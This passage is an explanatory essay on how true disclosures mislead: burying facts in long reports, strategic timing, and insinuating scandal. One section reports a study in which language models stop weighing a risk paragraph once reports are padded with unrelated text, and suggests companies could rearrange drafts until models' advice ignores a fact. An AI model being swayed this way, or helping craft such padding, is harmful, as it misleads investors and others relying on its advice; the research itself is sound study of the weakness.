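Long reports misled receivers, who guessed too high by an average of 1.18 when the secret number was 1 and by 0.94 when it was 2. Part of this error was unavoidable, because nobody can guess too low when the answer is 1, and the computer made a random guess for anyone who ran out of time. But receivers also guessed too high when senders used long reports for numbers in the middle of the range, where they could have erred in either direction.

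Few receivers were naive about what a long report meant. After the last round, the experimenters asked them for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The true average was 3.6 and their average answer was 2.5, so they were if anything too suspicious. Only 12.6 per cent answered too high. Yet during the game, receivers who saw such reports had guessed 4.2 on average.

Jin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to overconfidence. In some sessions, participants took a short test in which they added up 20 numbers at a time, and 33.8 per cent overestimated how well they did. Someone who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 should distrust the answer, since senders with a 7 seldom write long reports. A receiver who is too sure of her arithmetic will guess 7 anyway. When the researchers modelled the guesses, they could explain the errors on middle numbers only by including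 the measured overconfidence as well as the measured share of naive receivers.

A hostile reader can therefore know that a discloser is burying something and still come away with a false belief, because he makes mistakes in working through the material and trusts his own reading of it. These mistakes benefit the discloser whatever the reader thinks of his motives, and even if the reader does not expect important facts to be prominent.

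Feedback helped less here than in the same researchers' experiment on silence. Receivers' mistakes shrank over the 30 rounds, but senders still gained from long reports in the second half. The median guess was correct for every secret number, so a minority of receivers accounted for much of the error, as in Enke's experiments.

Adding up 20 numbers is only roughly like reading a long report. Every number counted towards the answer, so the experiment tested whether people could process difficult material, not whether they could find one important fact among thousands of trivial ones. Vague wording may have a similar effect to difficult arithmetic. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found that senders profited from vague messages by fooling receivers who lacked strategic sophistication.

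### Warnings that investors overlook

Annual reports provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) studied the annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report became about six times as long over that period. Its financial tables usually show last year's figures beside this year's, but investors have to compare the two reports themselves to see how the text has changed.

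The researchers made that comparison by computer, using four measures of similarity. One of them, the Jaccard measure, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. In the researchers' example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, for a score of 0.83. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share two out of eight, for a score of 0.25.

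Each month, they sorted companies into five groups by how much their latest reports had changed. They calculated the return from buying shares in the companies with the fewest changes and betting against those with the most. After allowing for standard measures of risk, this strategy earned 0.34 to 0.58 per cent a month, or up to 7 per cent a year. When they looked only at the section on risks, it earned 1.88 per cent a month. Most changes were bad news, and 86 per cent made the tone more negative. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, and fell only when the bad news emerged in some other way.

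The medical company Baxter is their main example. In an earlier annual report, Baxter had said that "additional charges" were possible in connection with its Colleague infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs to patients. In the report it filed on 23 February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and used the word "recall" 50% more often than the year before. The share price did not react. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening their rules on such pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares lost more than a fifth of their value in the two weeks around those articles.

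These results are good evidence that investors overlook warnings in long documents, but they do not show that companies meant to hide anything. A company trying to keep investors calm would be unlikely to add the word "substantial". Fear of lawsuits is a simpler explanation, which Cohen and colleagues also suggest, because most shareholder suits over omissions concern bad news. They also cite Li (2008), who found that companies with lower earnings write annual reports that are harder to read. This could be deliberate, but bad results may also take longer to explain.

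Two further findings support inattention as the cause. The strategy earned less when many investors had downloaded a company's reports for both years together, presumably to compare them. Investors also had less trouble with changes in the text when the company itself compared the years, using phrases such as "compared to last year", which seem to have partly offset the length of the reports.

### How US courts recognise burying

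US law has treated excessive disclosure as a danger since at least 1976, when the Supreme Court decided *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* National Industries owned 34 per cent of TSC and wanted to acquire the rest. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement asking them to approve the deal, and one shareholder sued, arguing that the statement left out important facts about National's control of TSC and the terms of the deal.

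The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how important a fact must be before omitting it breaks the law. A lower court had included any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, because managers who risked heavy damages for leaving out minor details might protect themselves by burying shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". It therefore required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, or, in other words, that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

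The avalanche was the Court's prediction of how managers would respond to a strict rule. The Court did not hold that burying a fact was itself unlawful, but prominence did affect its decision. Because the statement prominently displayed National's 34 per cent stake and its five seats on TSC's ten-member board, the Court would not say that the missing details about who chaired the board and its executive committee were obviously important.

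Lower courts address burying more directly through the buried facts doctrine, which a federal appeals court set out in *Werner v. Werner* (2001). According to Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015), the doctrine applies when a company hides a fact in a long document, or reveals it piecemeal, so that a reasonable investor would not see how the facts are related or what they mean together.

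Judges pay particular attention to whether an obscure passage undermines a prominent one. In *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester Co.* (1977), a company invited shareholders to exchange their shares for those of another company. The prospectus described special voting rules that applied to the old shares and would also apply to the new ones. A court had already struck down the rules for the old shares, but the prospectus disclosed this only in a note to the accounts on its second-to-last page. The judge found the prospectus highly misleading. A later letter to shareholders did not correct the problem, because it did not tell them to disregard the earlier description.

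Courts also consider whether a reader would connect facts scattered through a disclosure. Inquirer Business describes *National Home Products v. Gray* (1976), in which a company had sued its former president over a loss of tobacco stock. One document mentioned the suit on page 20 and its connection with the tobacco loss on page 10. The amount of the loss, $936,000, appeared only in a separate financial statement, and the company gave no page number for it. The court thought a reasonable shareholder reading the 80 pages would probably miss the connection.

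*Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) discusses *Vento v. Curry* (2017), in which the connection was even harder to make. A company's financial adviser stood to earn fees from lending money for a merger on which it was advising. The company argued that shareholders could calculate the amount. One document listed $14.025 million in financing fees. Another, filed months earlier, stated about 100 pages in that an affiliate of the adviser was providing 40 per cent of the loan. Multiplying the two figures gives about $5.6 million. The Delaware court halted the shareholder vote, saying that one would expect to find an adviser's conflicts of interest "in plain English in one place".

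Disclosing a fact in an obscure place can be acceptable if a reasonable reader would look there. Greco cites a 1991 Delaware decision that allowed a company to put directors' exact shareholdings in an exhibit, since anyone who wanted the figures would naturally turn to it. A 1990 Delaware decision accepted a footnote about litigation, partly because the same facts appeared in the main text of an attached annual report to which the company repeatedly referred readers. The judge in that case said no bright-line test could settle whether a fact was buried.

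How much burying a court will tolerate depends heavily on how important the fact is. About two weeks before *Vento*, the same Delaware court had accepted an investment bank's disclosure in its own 319-page filing. The bank was advising a company on its sale and also owned shares in the buyer. Greco reconciles the two decisions by noting that the bank owned more of its client than of the buyer, so there was no significant conflict to reveal.

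The reasonable shareholder in these cases reads with some care but does not search old filings unless told where to look. Courts therefore ask what such a reader would probably miss. They can judge this from the documents without first establishing why the company arranged them as it did.

### Whether AI readers make burying futile

Bulk and obscurity hide facts because readers have limited time and patience, and software might remove both limits. Even ordinary search makes page 312 as easy to reach as page 1, but it helps only people who know what to look for. A resident who searched the water report for "lead" would not find a sentence that used only the chemical symbol "Pb". A language model could put that sentence in plain language, and could read all 9,000 rows.

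Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) made an early case for this kind of optimism in *Bloated Disclosures*. They reported that ChatGPT's summaries of companies' disclosures were much shorter than the originals and explained stock market reactions better. According to Chicago Booth's *The Equation*, they estimated that about 70 per cent of the text was bloat, by comparing its length with that of an ideal summary. Nikolaev withdrew the preprint in October 2025, so it is safer to treat it as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

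A model may be able to find a fact and still give it too little weight. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this with the annual reports of twelve US companies. They wrote a paragraph for each company describing a specific risk, such as a costly legal settlement, and inserted it into a condensed version of the report. They then asked a language model for an investment judgement, and measured the paragraph's influence as follows:

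influence = judgement with the risk paragraph − average judgement with five neutral paragraphs in its place

Next, they padded the reports with unrelated financial and legal prose, from 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) up to 128,000, without changing the information about the company. In the shortest version, the risk paragraph made their main model 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend selling. At 8,000 tokens the effect was 0.5 points, and at 128,000 it was 0.4, no more than an irrelevant paragraph might produce. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly about the risk in the longest reports, it answered correctly for all twelve companies.

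The same thing happened with real company disclosures. Liu and Liu removed a genuine warning from each of 20 complete annual reports. This made essentially no difference to the model's judgement, although it could find the warning in all 20 original reports when asked. In another test, they varied the severity of the risk from harmless to nearly ruinous. In the longest documents, the model could still mostly rank the risks by severity, but the gap between its responses to the mildest and the most severe shrank by a factor of 5.6.

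The draft is preliminary, and its main model was small. A larger model from the same family still responded by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, so the strongest models of late 2026 may cope with any ordinary annual report. Even so, testing whether a model can find a fact will not show whether the fact affects its advice.

Letting the model reason for longer did not restore the paragraph's influence. Having it summarise the report in chunks removed the influence even from the shortest documents, because the summaries left the risk out. A brief, structured restatement of the risk immediately before the model made its judgement did help, raising the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points. But somebody has to decide which risk to restate, and a resident who has never thought about lead will not ask the model to look for it.

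Companies also changed how they write once machines commonly read their reports, according to research by Cao and colleagues (2023) that Liu and Liu cite. Such changes could make important facts easier for software to find. But a company could also bury a fact by testing its draft on popular models and rearranging the text until the fact no longer changed their advice. Liu and Liu do not report that any company has done this, but in their experiments with weaker models, adding unrelated text was enough to have this effect.

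## Choosing when to release a fact

A government or company can state an important fact on the first page, in plain language, and still mislead people by choosing when to release it. Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to build a bridge. The council has told residents that the bridge will cost £50 million, but its engineers now expect it to cost £90 million. The council has to publish the new estimate eventually, but it can legally choose when.

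### Four ways a date can mislead

The council could publish the estimate when people are paying attention to something else, such as on the day of a royal funeral. Residents who miss it will go on believing the old figure, which the council knows is out of date. Residents who never heard the old figure may assume they would have heard if the costs had got out of hand. Both groups end up with a false belief, whereas a visitor who expects no news of the bridge just stays ignorant. A discloser can also create its own distraction, for instance by revealing somebody else's scandal.

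The council could also publish the new estimate the day after the vote. Everybody might know the true cost within a week, but residents would have voted believing that £50 million was still the council's best estimate, and the council could still truthfully say that it had disclosed the new one. Customers are in a similar position when an AI developer publishes its safety tests weeks after they have started using a model. If residents had known that the engineers were still revising the figure, they would have voted without knowing the result, but they would not have been misled about it.

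Opponents of the bridge could release a fact just before the vote, so that nobody has time to check it. On the last evening, they might publish a genuine memo in which an engineer reports cracks in a support. The cracks were in a scale model of a design the council has since rejected, but a journalist would need two days to find that out. The memo is a half-truth, and residents go to the polls believing the bridge is unsafe. If the cracks were in the current design, wary residents might make the opposite mistake and dismiss the memo as a last-minute trick.

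The order in which facts come out can also determine a first impression. Suppose the council announces in March that the bridge will cut the journey to the hospital by 20 minutes, and in April that it will do so only at night. A resident who reasons by Bayes' rule will reach the same final belief in either order. If she starts at even odds that the bridge is worthwhile, and the good news multiplies those odds by four while the bad news divides them by four, she will finish at even odds. But between the announcements she will be 80 per cent confident that the bridge is worthwhile if the good news comes first, and 20 per cent confident if the bad news does.

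The order of announcements can therefore mislead people who act before the second one or never see it. It can also mislead people who stick to their first impression, as most of Enke's participants did, although the experiment did not vary the order of the evidence.

### Jo Moore's email

Officials seldom write down that they are choosing a date because the public will be distracted. Jo Moore, an adviser to the British transport and local government minister Stephen Byers, did so on 11 September 2001, after hijacked airliners had struck the World Trade Center. According to Hansard's *Ministerial Conduct (DTLR)*, the record of a later parliamentary debate, she emailed colleagues at 2.55 pm that it was "now a very good day to get out anything we want to bury", and suggested councillors' expenses.

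The speaker in that debate said the towers collapsed between 3 and 3.30 pm British time, so the email came before the collapse. An official's later account in The Independent, *‘A good day to bury bad news’*, gives the same time for the email but wrongly places it after the collapse.

The department published its document on councillors' expenses the next day. Byers told Parliament in October that it had planned this date the week before (Hansard, 2001). The email is strong evidence of what Moore wanted, but if Byers was right, it did not change when the public learned of the expenses. Anyone who missed the document because of the attacks probably just didn't know about a minor change. The email leaked a month later, and Moore had to apologise. *Jo Moore and Martin Sixsmith*, a sceptical account, describes the row as a storm in a teacup, though it notes that a parliamentary committee disagreed.

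### The dispute over Friday earnings news

Companies listed on US stock markets announce their earnings every quarter and largely choose the day and hour. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of announcement dates, and they have argued for years about whether Friday is a good day to hide bad news.

DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied 143,583 announcements from January 1995 to June 2006, including 8,166 on Fridays. They measured how far each one differed from what analysts had expected:

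surprise = (announced earnings per share − median forecast) ÷ share price

They then compared share returns after the best and worst surprises. For announcements made Monday to Thursday, the gap was 5.8 percentage points by the end of the next trading day. For Friday announcements, this gap was about 15 per cent smaller, but the delayed reaction, measured up to 75 trading days after the announcement, was about 70 per cent larger. About 60 per cent of the total reaction to Friday news was delayed, compared with 40 per cent for other days.

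DellaVigna and Pollet concluded that the weekend distracts investors, who catch up only when they next think about the company. If so, when investors overlook bad results on a Friday, their view of the company stays outdated and its shares stay overpriced for weeks. A manager who cares about the current share price would then want to announce bad news on a Friday, and earnings surprises were worse on Fridays than on other days.

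Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argued in reply that the weaker reactions on Fridays came from differences between companies, not from the day itself. They divided companies into those that had made at least one Friday announcement and those that had made none, and compared the two groups from Monday to Thursday. The companies that sometimes announced on Fridays got weaker reactions on each of those days too, which investors being distracted on Fridays would not explain. Within that group, investors reacted no differently on Fridays than on other days. The same pattern held for earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and new share issues. Vedrashko (2016) compares the original mistake to including women in a study of how often prostate cancer spreads.

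DellaVigna and Pollet had conceded that they could not fully control for differences between companies. They also tested a smaller sample of 27,130 announcements from companies that made between 10 and 90 per cent of their announcements on Fridays. In that sample, the immediate reaction to Friday news was closer to normal, but the extra delayed reaction was larger than before. The objection therefore seems to weaken their evidence on immediate reactions more than their evidence on delayed ones. Their evidence on trading also depended on how they made the comparison. Announcements raised trading volume about 20 per cent less on Fridays, but only 8 per cent less when DellaVigna and Pollet compared each company's Friday announcements with its own announcements on other days. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for trading across the whole market.

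deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, measured attention more directly. They took 120,165 announcements from 2000 to 2011 and counted news articles, downloads of company filings and Google searches. They also recorded how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. The table shows how these measures changed after the stock market closed, compared with earlier in the day, and on the busiest days for announcements, compared with the quietest.

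| | After the market closed | Busiest days | Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer | Generally no difference |
| Speed of analysts' updates | 7% slower | 4% slower | Generally no difference |
| Downloads of filings | 19% fewer | 30% fewer | Generally no difference |
| Google searches | No change | 2% fewer | Generally no difference |
| Average earnings surprise | 70% lower | 100% lower | 190% lower |

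Companies thus released worse news when people paid less attention, but also on Fridays, when attention was no lower. deHaan and colleagues suggest that managers either misjudge Fridays or choose them for some other reason. The timing can also reveal that the news is bad. Share prices fell when companies merely scheduled an announcement for a Friday, which suggests that investors had learned to expect bad news.

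These patterns do not show why a particular company chose its date, and deHaan and colleagues call managers' intentions "unobservable". In any given year, 82 per cent of companies changed the weekday of their announcement at least once. The researchers suspect that most changes had harmless causes such as scheduling conflicts, and these would make any dishonest changes hard to spot. Managers usually have the opportunity to choose a date that suits their news, because 88 per cent of announcements for which the researchers had scheduling data were scheduled after the quarter had ended, when managers probably had a good idea of the results.

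Friday evenings look more suspicious than Fridays in general. In a second article, *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko found that companies announced their worst earnings news on Friday evenings. They were also less likely to hold a conference call, at which investors could ask questions. Insiders bought shares after good results and sold after bad ones, and the delayed price reaction was larger than at any other time of the week. Busy schedules might explain the late hour, but not all of these patterns.

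Two studies use changes outside companies' control instead of comparing companies that chose different dates. *The five-day workweek system and investor inattention* (2017) uses a reform in South Korea, whose financial sector stopped working on Saturdays in 2002. Before the reform, investors reacted more strongly to Friday news at first and less strongly later. After it, the pattern reversed. *Calendar rotations* (Noh, So and Verdi, 2021) uses the fact that months begin on different weekdays. If one company reports on the third Thursday of the month and another on the 18th, which one reports first varies from month to month. The study isolates such shifts, which were unrelated to measures of the news itself. Companies that moved earlier in the order because of them received more attention from investors and the media. MIT Sloan gives the sample as 19,252 company quarters between 2004 and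 2017.

Timing therefore affects attention, and companies tend to release bad news when attention is low. It is still unclear whether US investors neglect news simply because it comes on a Friday. The US and Korean results could both be right, since investors' working habits differ between countries and periods.

Companies also use timing to help readers. In *Timing Complex News to Target Attention*, Cuñat and Groen-Xu (2023) studied the filings that US companies must make within four business days of an unexpected event. If a company files just before 5.30 pm, investors have 16 hours to read the document before the stock market opens. If it files just after, the document appears at 6 am along with many others, and investors have only three and a half hours. Filings just before the cutoff were about 1,000 words longer on average and harder to read. They also attracted more downloads, and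 share prices settled faster afterwards. A company that wanted to exploit inattention would have filed its most difficult documents just after the cutoff.

### Military operations and executive orders

Governments can choose when to act as well as when to publish. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, combined daily records of Israeli and Palestinian attacks with the content of evening news on the main US television networks. Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before other important events were due to dominate the news. The pattern held for attacks that risked civilian casualties and could be postponed without too much disadvantage. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

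Several details make coincidence unlikely. The pattern appeared only with events that planners could have foreseen, such as a scheduled election, and not with surprises such as an earthquake. Acting the day before an event also makes sense if the aim is to reduce next-day coverage, which tended to be more emotional and negative. FREE Policy Brief (2017) quotes an Israeli account of military planning in which commanders schedule helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph. This shows that at least some planners thought about coverage, but not that they consulted the US news calendar.

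*Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2021) found a similar pattern in executive orders, which US presidents can issue without a vote in Congress. Over four decades, presidents were more likely to sign them the day before other important stories dominated the news, but only under divided government, when Congress is more likely to criticise them. This makes coincidence less plausible, because big news stories do not depend on which party controls Congress. According to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The Politics of Distraction*, the orders most likely to attract bad publicity showed the pattern.

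Both studies are good evidence that governments, on average, time their actions to avoid attention. They cannot show why a government chose the date of any particular attack or order, because some would have fallen before a busy news day anyway. They also did not measure what the public believed, so they cannot show whether people were misled or just left ignorant.

### Why a late revelation is less convincing

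News that comes out just before a decision may get plenty of attention, but people have little time to check it. In *When to Drop a Bombshell*, Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2017) modelled the choice of when to release information. In their model, a sender is either good or bad and wants to look good by a fixed deadline. Only she knows whether and when she has something to release. Once she releases it, the public gradually learns more about which type she is. Releasing early exposes her to more scrutiny, so it also signals that she has little to fear.

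A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works in an election. Suppose 100 campaigns each obtain an accusation against a rival, and half of the accusations are true. Of the 50 true accusations, campaigns get 25 early and 25 just before polling day, and the 50 false ones are split the same way. Journalists have an 80 per cent chance of exposing a false accusation released early, but only a 10 per cent chance of exposing one released late. They never discredit a true one.

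Campaigns that have true accusations early will release them at once, while those with false ones will wait. Voters will then hear 25 true accusations and 50 false ones at the last minute. Journalists will expose five of the false ones, so voters who understand the situation will give each of the others this chance of being true:

25 ÷ (25 + 45) ≈ 0.36

A campaign with a false accusation does better by waiting. If it waits, the accusation has a 90 per cent chance of escaping exposure, and voters will then think it 36 per cent likely to be true, so their belief averages 32 per cent. If it releases the accusation early, the accusation has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving scrutiny, and voters will then believe it completely, so their belief averages 20 per cent. A campaign with a true accusation does better by releasing it early, because voters will believe it completely, compared with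 36 per cent if it waits.

If every campaign had its material early, a late release would prove that the accusation was false. Campaigns that make false accusations benefit because some honest campaigns really did get their material late, just as the sellers of bad bicycles benefited from sellers who had no certificate. Voters who allow for the timing are right on average, although they give too little credit to the 25 late accusations that are true. Voters who ignored the timing and assumed that half of all late accusations were true would give each surviving one a 53 per cent chance of being true.

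Gratton and colleagues' full model also predicts that bad senders release information later than good ones. They found support for its predictions in the timing of US presidential scandals and initial public offerings. Holden (2020) adds in *Vital Signs* that, since the late 1970s, scandals have become more frequent as elections approach. This rise alone would be weak evidence that campaigns hold material back, since journalists and opponents also search harder for damaging information before an election.

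The same reasoning applies to accusations that are true but incomplete. In the bridge example, with more time, people would have learned that the cracks were in a model of a rejected design. Campaigners who knew this would have had good reason to wait until the last evening, even though the memo was genuine.

### The FBI director's letter

In July 2016, FBI director James Comey publicly recommended that prosecutors not charge Hillary Clinton, the Democratic presidential candidate, over her use of a private email server as secretary of state. On 28 October, eleven days before the election, he truthfully told Congress in a letter that the FBI had found more emails that appeared relevant but could not yet tell whether they were significant. Talking Points Memo's *Top FBI Officials Believed Fear Of Leaks Spurred Comey Release* describes the news as badly damaging to Clinton, though analysts disagree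 about whether it decided the election. Two days before the vote, Comey wrote to Congress again, saying that the emails had not changed the FBI's conclusion.

The October letter could easily mislead voters. They could not examine the emails, and the FBI had not finished examining them. Many readers would reasonably assume that an FBI director would not write so close to an election unless he had found something serious. Comey's statement that the emails might not be significant should have weakened that inference, but the unusual timing still suggested that they were.

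Whether he meant to mislead anyone is a separate matter. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined his decisions in *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018). In a statement on its findings, the office said that he had sent the letter without adequately consulting Justice Department leaders and "contrary to important Department norms". But the review found no evidence that political preferences had influenced the letter. According to Talking Points Memo, several senior FBI officials believed that fear of leaks from the bureau's New York office had played a part. A person who expects a fact to leak may publish it early without meaning to mislead anyone.

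Comey later said that he had faced a choice between speaking and concealing. He had told Congress that the investigation was complete, and by late October this was no longer true. If he had waited until after the election, people would have voted relying on a statement he knew was out of date, like the residents who still believed in the £50 million bridge. Either date risked leaving voters with a false belief, so even if the letter misled some of them, that alone would not show that he chose the wrong date.

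A stronger criticism is that Comey treated the two candidates differently. The FBI was also investigating links between Donald Trump's campaign and Russia, but did not announce this before the vote. Washington Monthly's *The Two Comey Decisions That Gave Us President Trump* (2018) argues that Comey could have announced both investigations or neither. Because he spoke about one investigation, voters could take his silence about Trump to mean there was nothing to report. He publicly confirmed the Russia investigation in March 2017, four months after the election.

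## Scandal that suggests too much or distracts

Even a fact published promptly on the front page can be of little help with the question people are trying to answer. Suppose that, a month before the vote on the bridge, a newspaper truthfully reports that the council's chief engineer broke council rules by having dinner with a director of the construction company. Residents need to know whether the bridge is worth its price, and they learn very little about that from the dinner.

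The story can mislead residents in two ways. Some may conclude that the engineer took a bribe. This is insinuation, in which a true fact suggests guilt that it does not show. Others may not suspect a bribe but spend the month talking about the dinner and never notice that the estimated cost has risen to £90 million. This is displacement, in which a scandal draws attention away from facts that matter more. Either can happen without the other. A resident who follows the news closely might know the new cost and still wrongly believe that the engineer took a bribe, while the engineer's friends might be sure he is honest and still miss the new cost.

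### Lessig's argument about donations and votes

The best-known argument about insinuation comes from Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supports open government. He was on the advisory board of the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigns to put government information online. In *Against Transparency*, Lessig (2009) accepts that most transparency projects are useful. Car buyers, for example, can easily compare 36 miles per gallon with 21. But he objects to projects that match politicians' votes with the donations they received.

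One of his examples is a report on a climate bill by the website Maplight.org. Members of the House of Representatives who voted for an amendment to gut the bill had received an average of $37,700 from the oil, gas, coal and nuclear industries over about five years. Those who voted against it had received $11,304. Lessig's argument about comparisons like this runs roughly as follows:

1. The records of donations and votes are true, and technology has made it cheap to publish them and match them up.
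2. Donations sometimes influence votes, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them.
3. Even complete records cannot show which of these happened in a particular case.
4. Readers supply the most familiar explanation, which in Washington is that money bought the vote.
5. Checking that explanation takes more time than it is worth to most readers, so they reasonably don't check it.
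6. Publishing more of these records will therefore spread unfounded suspicion, and people will give up on politics instead of reforming it.

Lessig illustrates the third and fourth steps with Hillary Clinton's votes on a bankruptcy bill that credit card companies wanted. As first lady in 2000, she read an article about the harm it would do to poorer Americans, began calling it "that awful bill" and urged her husband to stop it. He let it die without signing it. She then became a senator for New York, received more than $140,000 from credit card and financial companies, and voted for the bill twice in 2001. In 2005 she opposed its final passage.

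Lessig says that everyone who hears about the $140,000 "knows" why she switched. But he points out that a senator for New York had other reasons to see the financial industry differently, since so much of it is based there. Clinton later said that she had supported the bill after winning changes to protect women who were owed child support. Lessig also counts the donations over two years but dates the votes to 2001, so a reader cannot tell how much of the money came before the votes. The donations may still have had an effect, but a reader who thinks the records prove it is mistaken about the evidence.

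The fifth step doesn't depend on readers being stupid. Lessig borrows a story from the journalist Peter Lewis, who is married. Security cameras at the hotel where he was staying filmed a much younger woman coming to his room and later leaving for dinner with his arm around her. Anyone could have found out that she was his daughter, but few strangers would have had reason to spend even five minutes on it. Rebutting a one-sentence accusation may take a page, and most readers will only see the accusation.

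One possible answer is to keep accusations quiet until somebody has checked them. Lessig describes how the medical journal *JAMA* tried this. A professor had complained that one of its authors had not disclosed a financial conflict of interest, and after waiting five months he published the complaint elsewhere. The journal then told anyone making such a charge to stay silent until it had investigated. When the policy became public, it looked like an attempt to silence critics, and *JAMA* reversed it.

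Lessig's remedy is to remove the large donations that cause the suspicion. If public money and donations of at most $100 per person funded election campaigns, nobody could plausibly say that a donor had bought a vote, and the records could stay open.

### Whether explanation can cure insinuation

Ellen Miller and Michael Klein, who co-founded the Sunlight Foundation, replied to Lessig in The New Republic's *TNR Debate* that nobody in their movement wanted to publish bare data. They said they trained more than a thousand reporters and bloggers a year to make sense of it. Lessig answered in the same debate that this missed his point, because training doesn't help when no one can draw meaning from the data.

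Lessig is right that training cannot teach people to see a politician's motive in a table of donations, but a reporter can use the table to decide whom to question. *Why Critics of Transparency Are Wrong* (Bass, Brian and Eisen, 2014) replies to critics other than Lessig, but it gives a useful example. Bass's name appeared several times in the White House visitor logs, which suggested influence. A reporter searched other databases, found that he was not a big donor, and rang him to ask what he had got out of the visits. Bass explained that he had been arguing for more open government. An innocent explanation like this only protects people if a reporter calls and readers see the result, and Lessig's fifth step gives reasons to doubt that this will happen.

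Others questioned whether the harm was real. The lawyer Floyd Abrams, writing in The New Republic, said that there had been no great outcry over Clinton's vote and that it was not an issue when she ran for president. Lessig replied that there had been an outcry, and that stories like this one had confirmed what many voters already thought of her. Neither cited polling, so the debate did little to test Lessig's sixth step, which is a prediction about public opinion.

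Weinberger, in *TNR Debate*, added that people who want to smear a politician have never needed data. He argued that secrecy also breeds suspicion, because the public has reason to distrust even what is released when officials with something to hide choose what comes out. As with other selected evidence, a voter who sees only the donations a party chose to publish would be right to wonder about the rest.

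Lessig agreed that disclosure should continue, so the most damaging objection may be that his remedy, public funding of every campaign, would not work. Zuckerman, a researcher and blogger, pointed out that people would still find suspicious connections by looking at whom politicians met and which jobs they took after leaving office. He gave the example of a blog that linked Lessig himself to the television network Al Jazeera because the network used copyright licences from Creative Commons, an organisation Lessig had founded. The blog then linked Lessig to a member of the network's staff, and through that person to an article that it misread as supporting terrorists. The links were real, but they were not evidence of Lessig's views. No campaign finance law would have prevented this, and Zuckerman concluded that readers have to learn to be more careful, especially with conclusions they want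 to draw.

### The climate scientists' emails

The readers Lessig describes lack the time to interpret what they see. Readers with plenty of time may still have a mistaken idea of what normal conduct looks like. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues that such mistaken ideas can make openness about science misleading.

The main example in Moore (2018), *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, is the release of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in November 2009, shortly before a major climate summit. Moore quotes several of them. In one, a scientist says he has used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". In another, a scientist says he and a colleague will "somehow" keep two papers he thinks are poor out of a major climate report.

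In the first email, "trick" meant a neat technique, and the "decline" was in past temperatures estimated from tree rings. After about 1960, some of these estimates fell while thermometers showed warming. The scientist had replaced the unreliable estimates with thermometer readings. Many people misread the email as an admission that scientists were hiding a fall in global temperatures.

Moore counts eight investigations and says the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud. But they did reveal real faults. An inquiry led by the civil servant Muir Russell concluded in 2010 that the resulting graph was misleading because the scientists had not explained how they joined the two kinds of data. It also criticised the unit for a lack of openness. The scandal suggested that the science was fraudulent, but the emails supported only a much less serious charge.

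John explains the mistake with a model of how non-experts learn from scientists. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out its two premises, which can be put more simply as:

- **The sociological premise:** scientific institutions work well enough that, when scientists make a claim, the best explanation is that it meets scientific standards.
- **The epistemological premise:** if a claim meets scientific standards, I should accept it.

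People who reject climate science usually accept the second premise and doubt the first. They judge whether institutions are working by comparing them with their own idea of good science, which John thinks is often wrong. For example, they may believe that good scientists never cling to a theory, but a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until there is enough evidence to test it. When they learn from a true report how scientists actually behave, they conclude that the institutions have failed, reject well-supported claims, and end up with a false belief about the climate.

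Raman and Pearce (2020), in *Learning the lessons of Climategate*, also trace the scandal partly to people's expectations, specifically the norm that openness is essential to validating scientific knowledge. Emails showing that salesmen had been secretive with their rivals would probably not have surprised anyone.

John draws a more controversial conclusion, that scientists have no basic duty to be open, sincere or honest. He thinks they should aim to "well-lead" their audience, which means bringing it to true beliefs even if this involves hiding uncertainties or claiming too much precision. Figdor recounts his example of a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep and shouts that there is a pack, because that will bring the villagers running. The villagers end up with the important true belief that the sheep are in danger. But John says scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking",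 which means asserting poorly established claims to achieve some other goal, such as a policy they favour.

### Objections to John

One can accept that openness misled people about the emails and still reject well-leading. Moore points out that well-leading fails if scientists admit to it, and that it needs an audience that already trusts them. If the audience finds out, scientists will look worse than if they had been open from the start. Some of the most damaging emails illustrate this danger, because they were about avoiding requests for information.

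Moore also argues that John leaves out the people who interpret science for everyone else. Most citizens rely on journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups they trust to judge climate scientists for them, and these people can learn enough about a field to tell good conduct from bad. In the 1980s and 1990s, AIDS activists did this for patients and challenged how researchers ran clinical trials. The suspicion that followed the emails likewise led to inquiries by people who were not climate scientists. Distrust can therefore prompt scrutiny that corrects a misleading first impression, although this takes months and, as with Lessig's rebuttals, many people will remember only the accusation.

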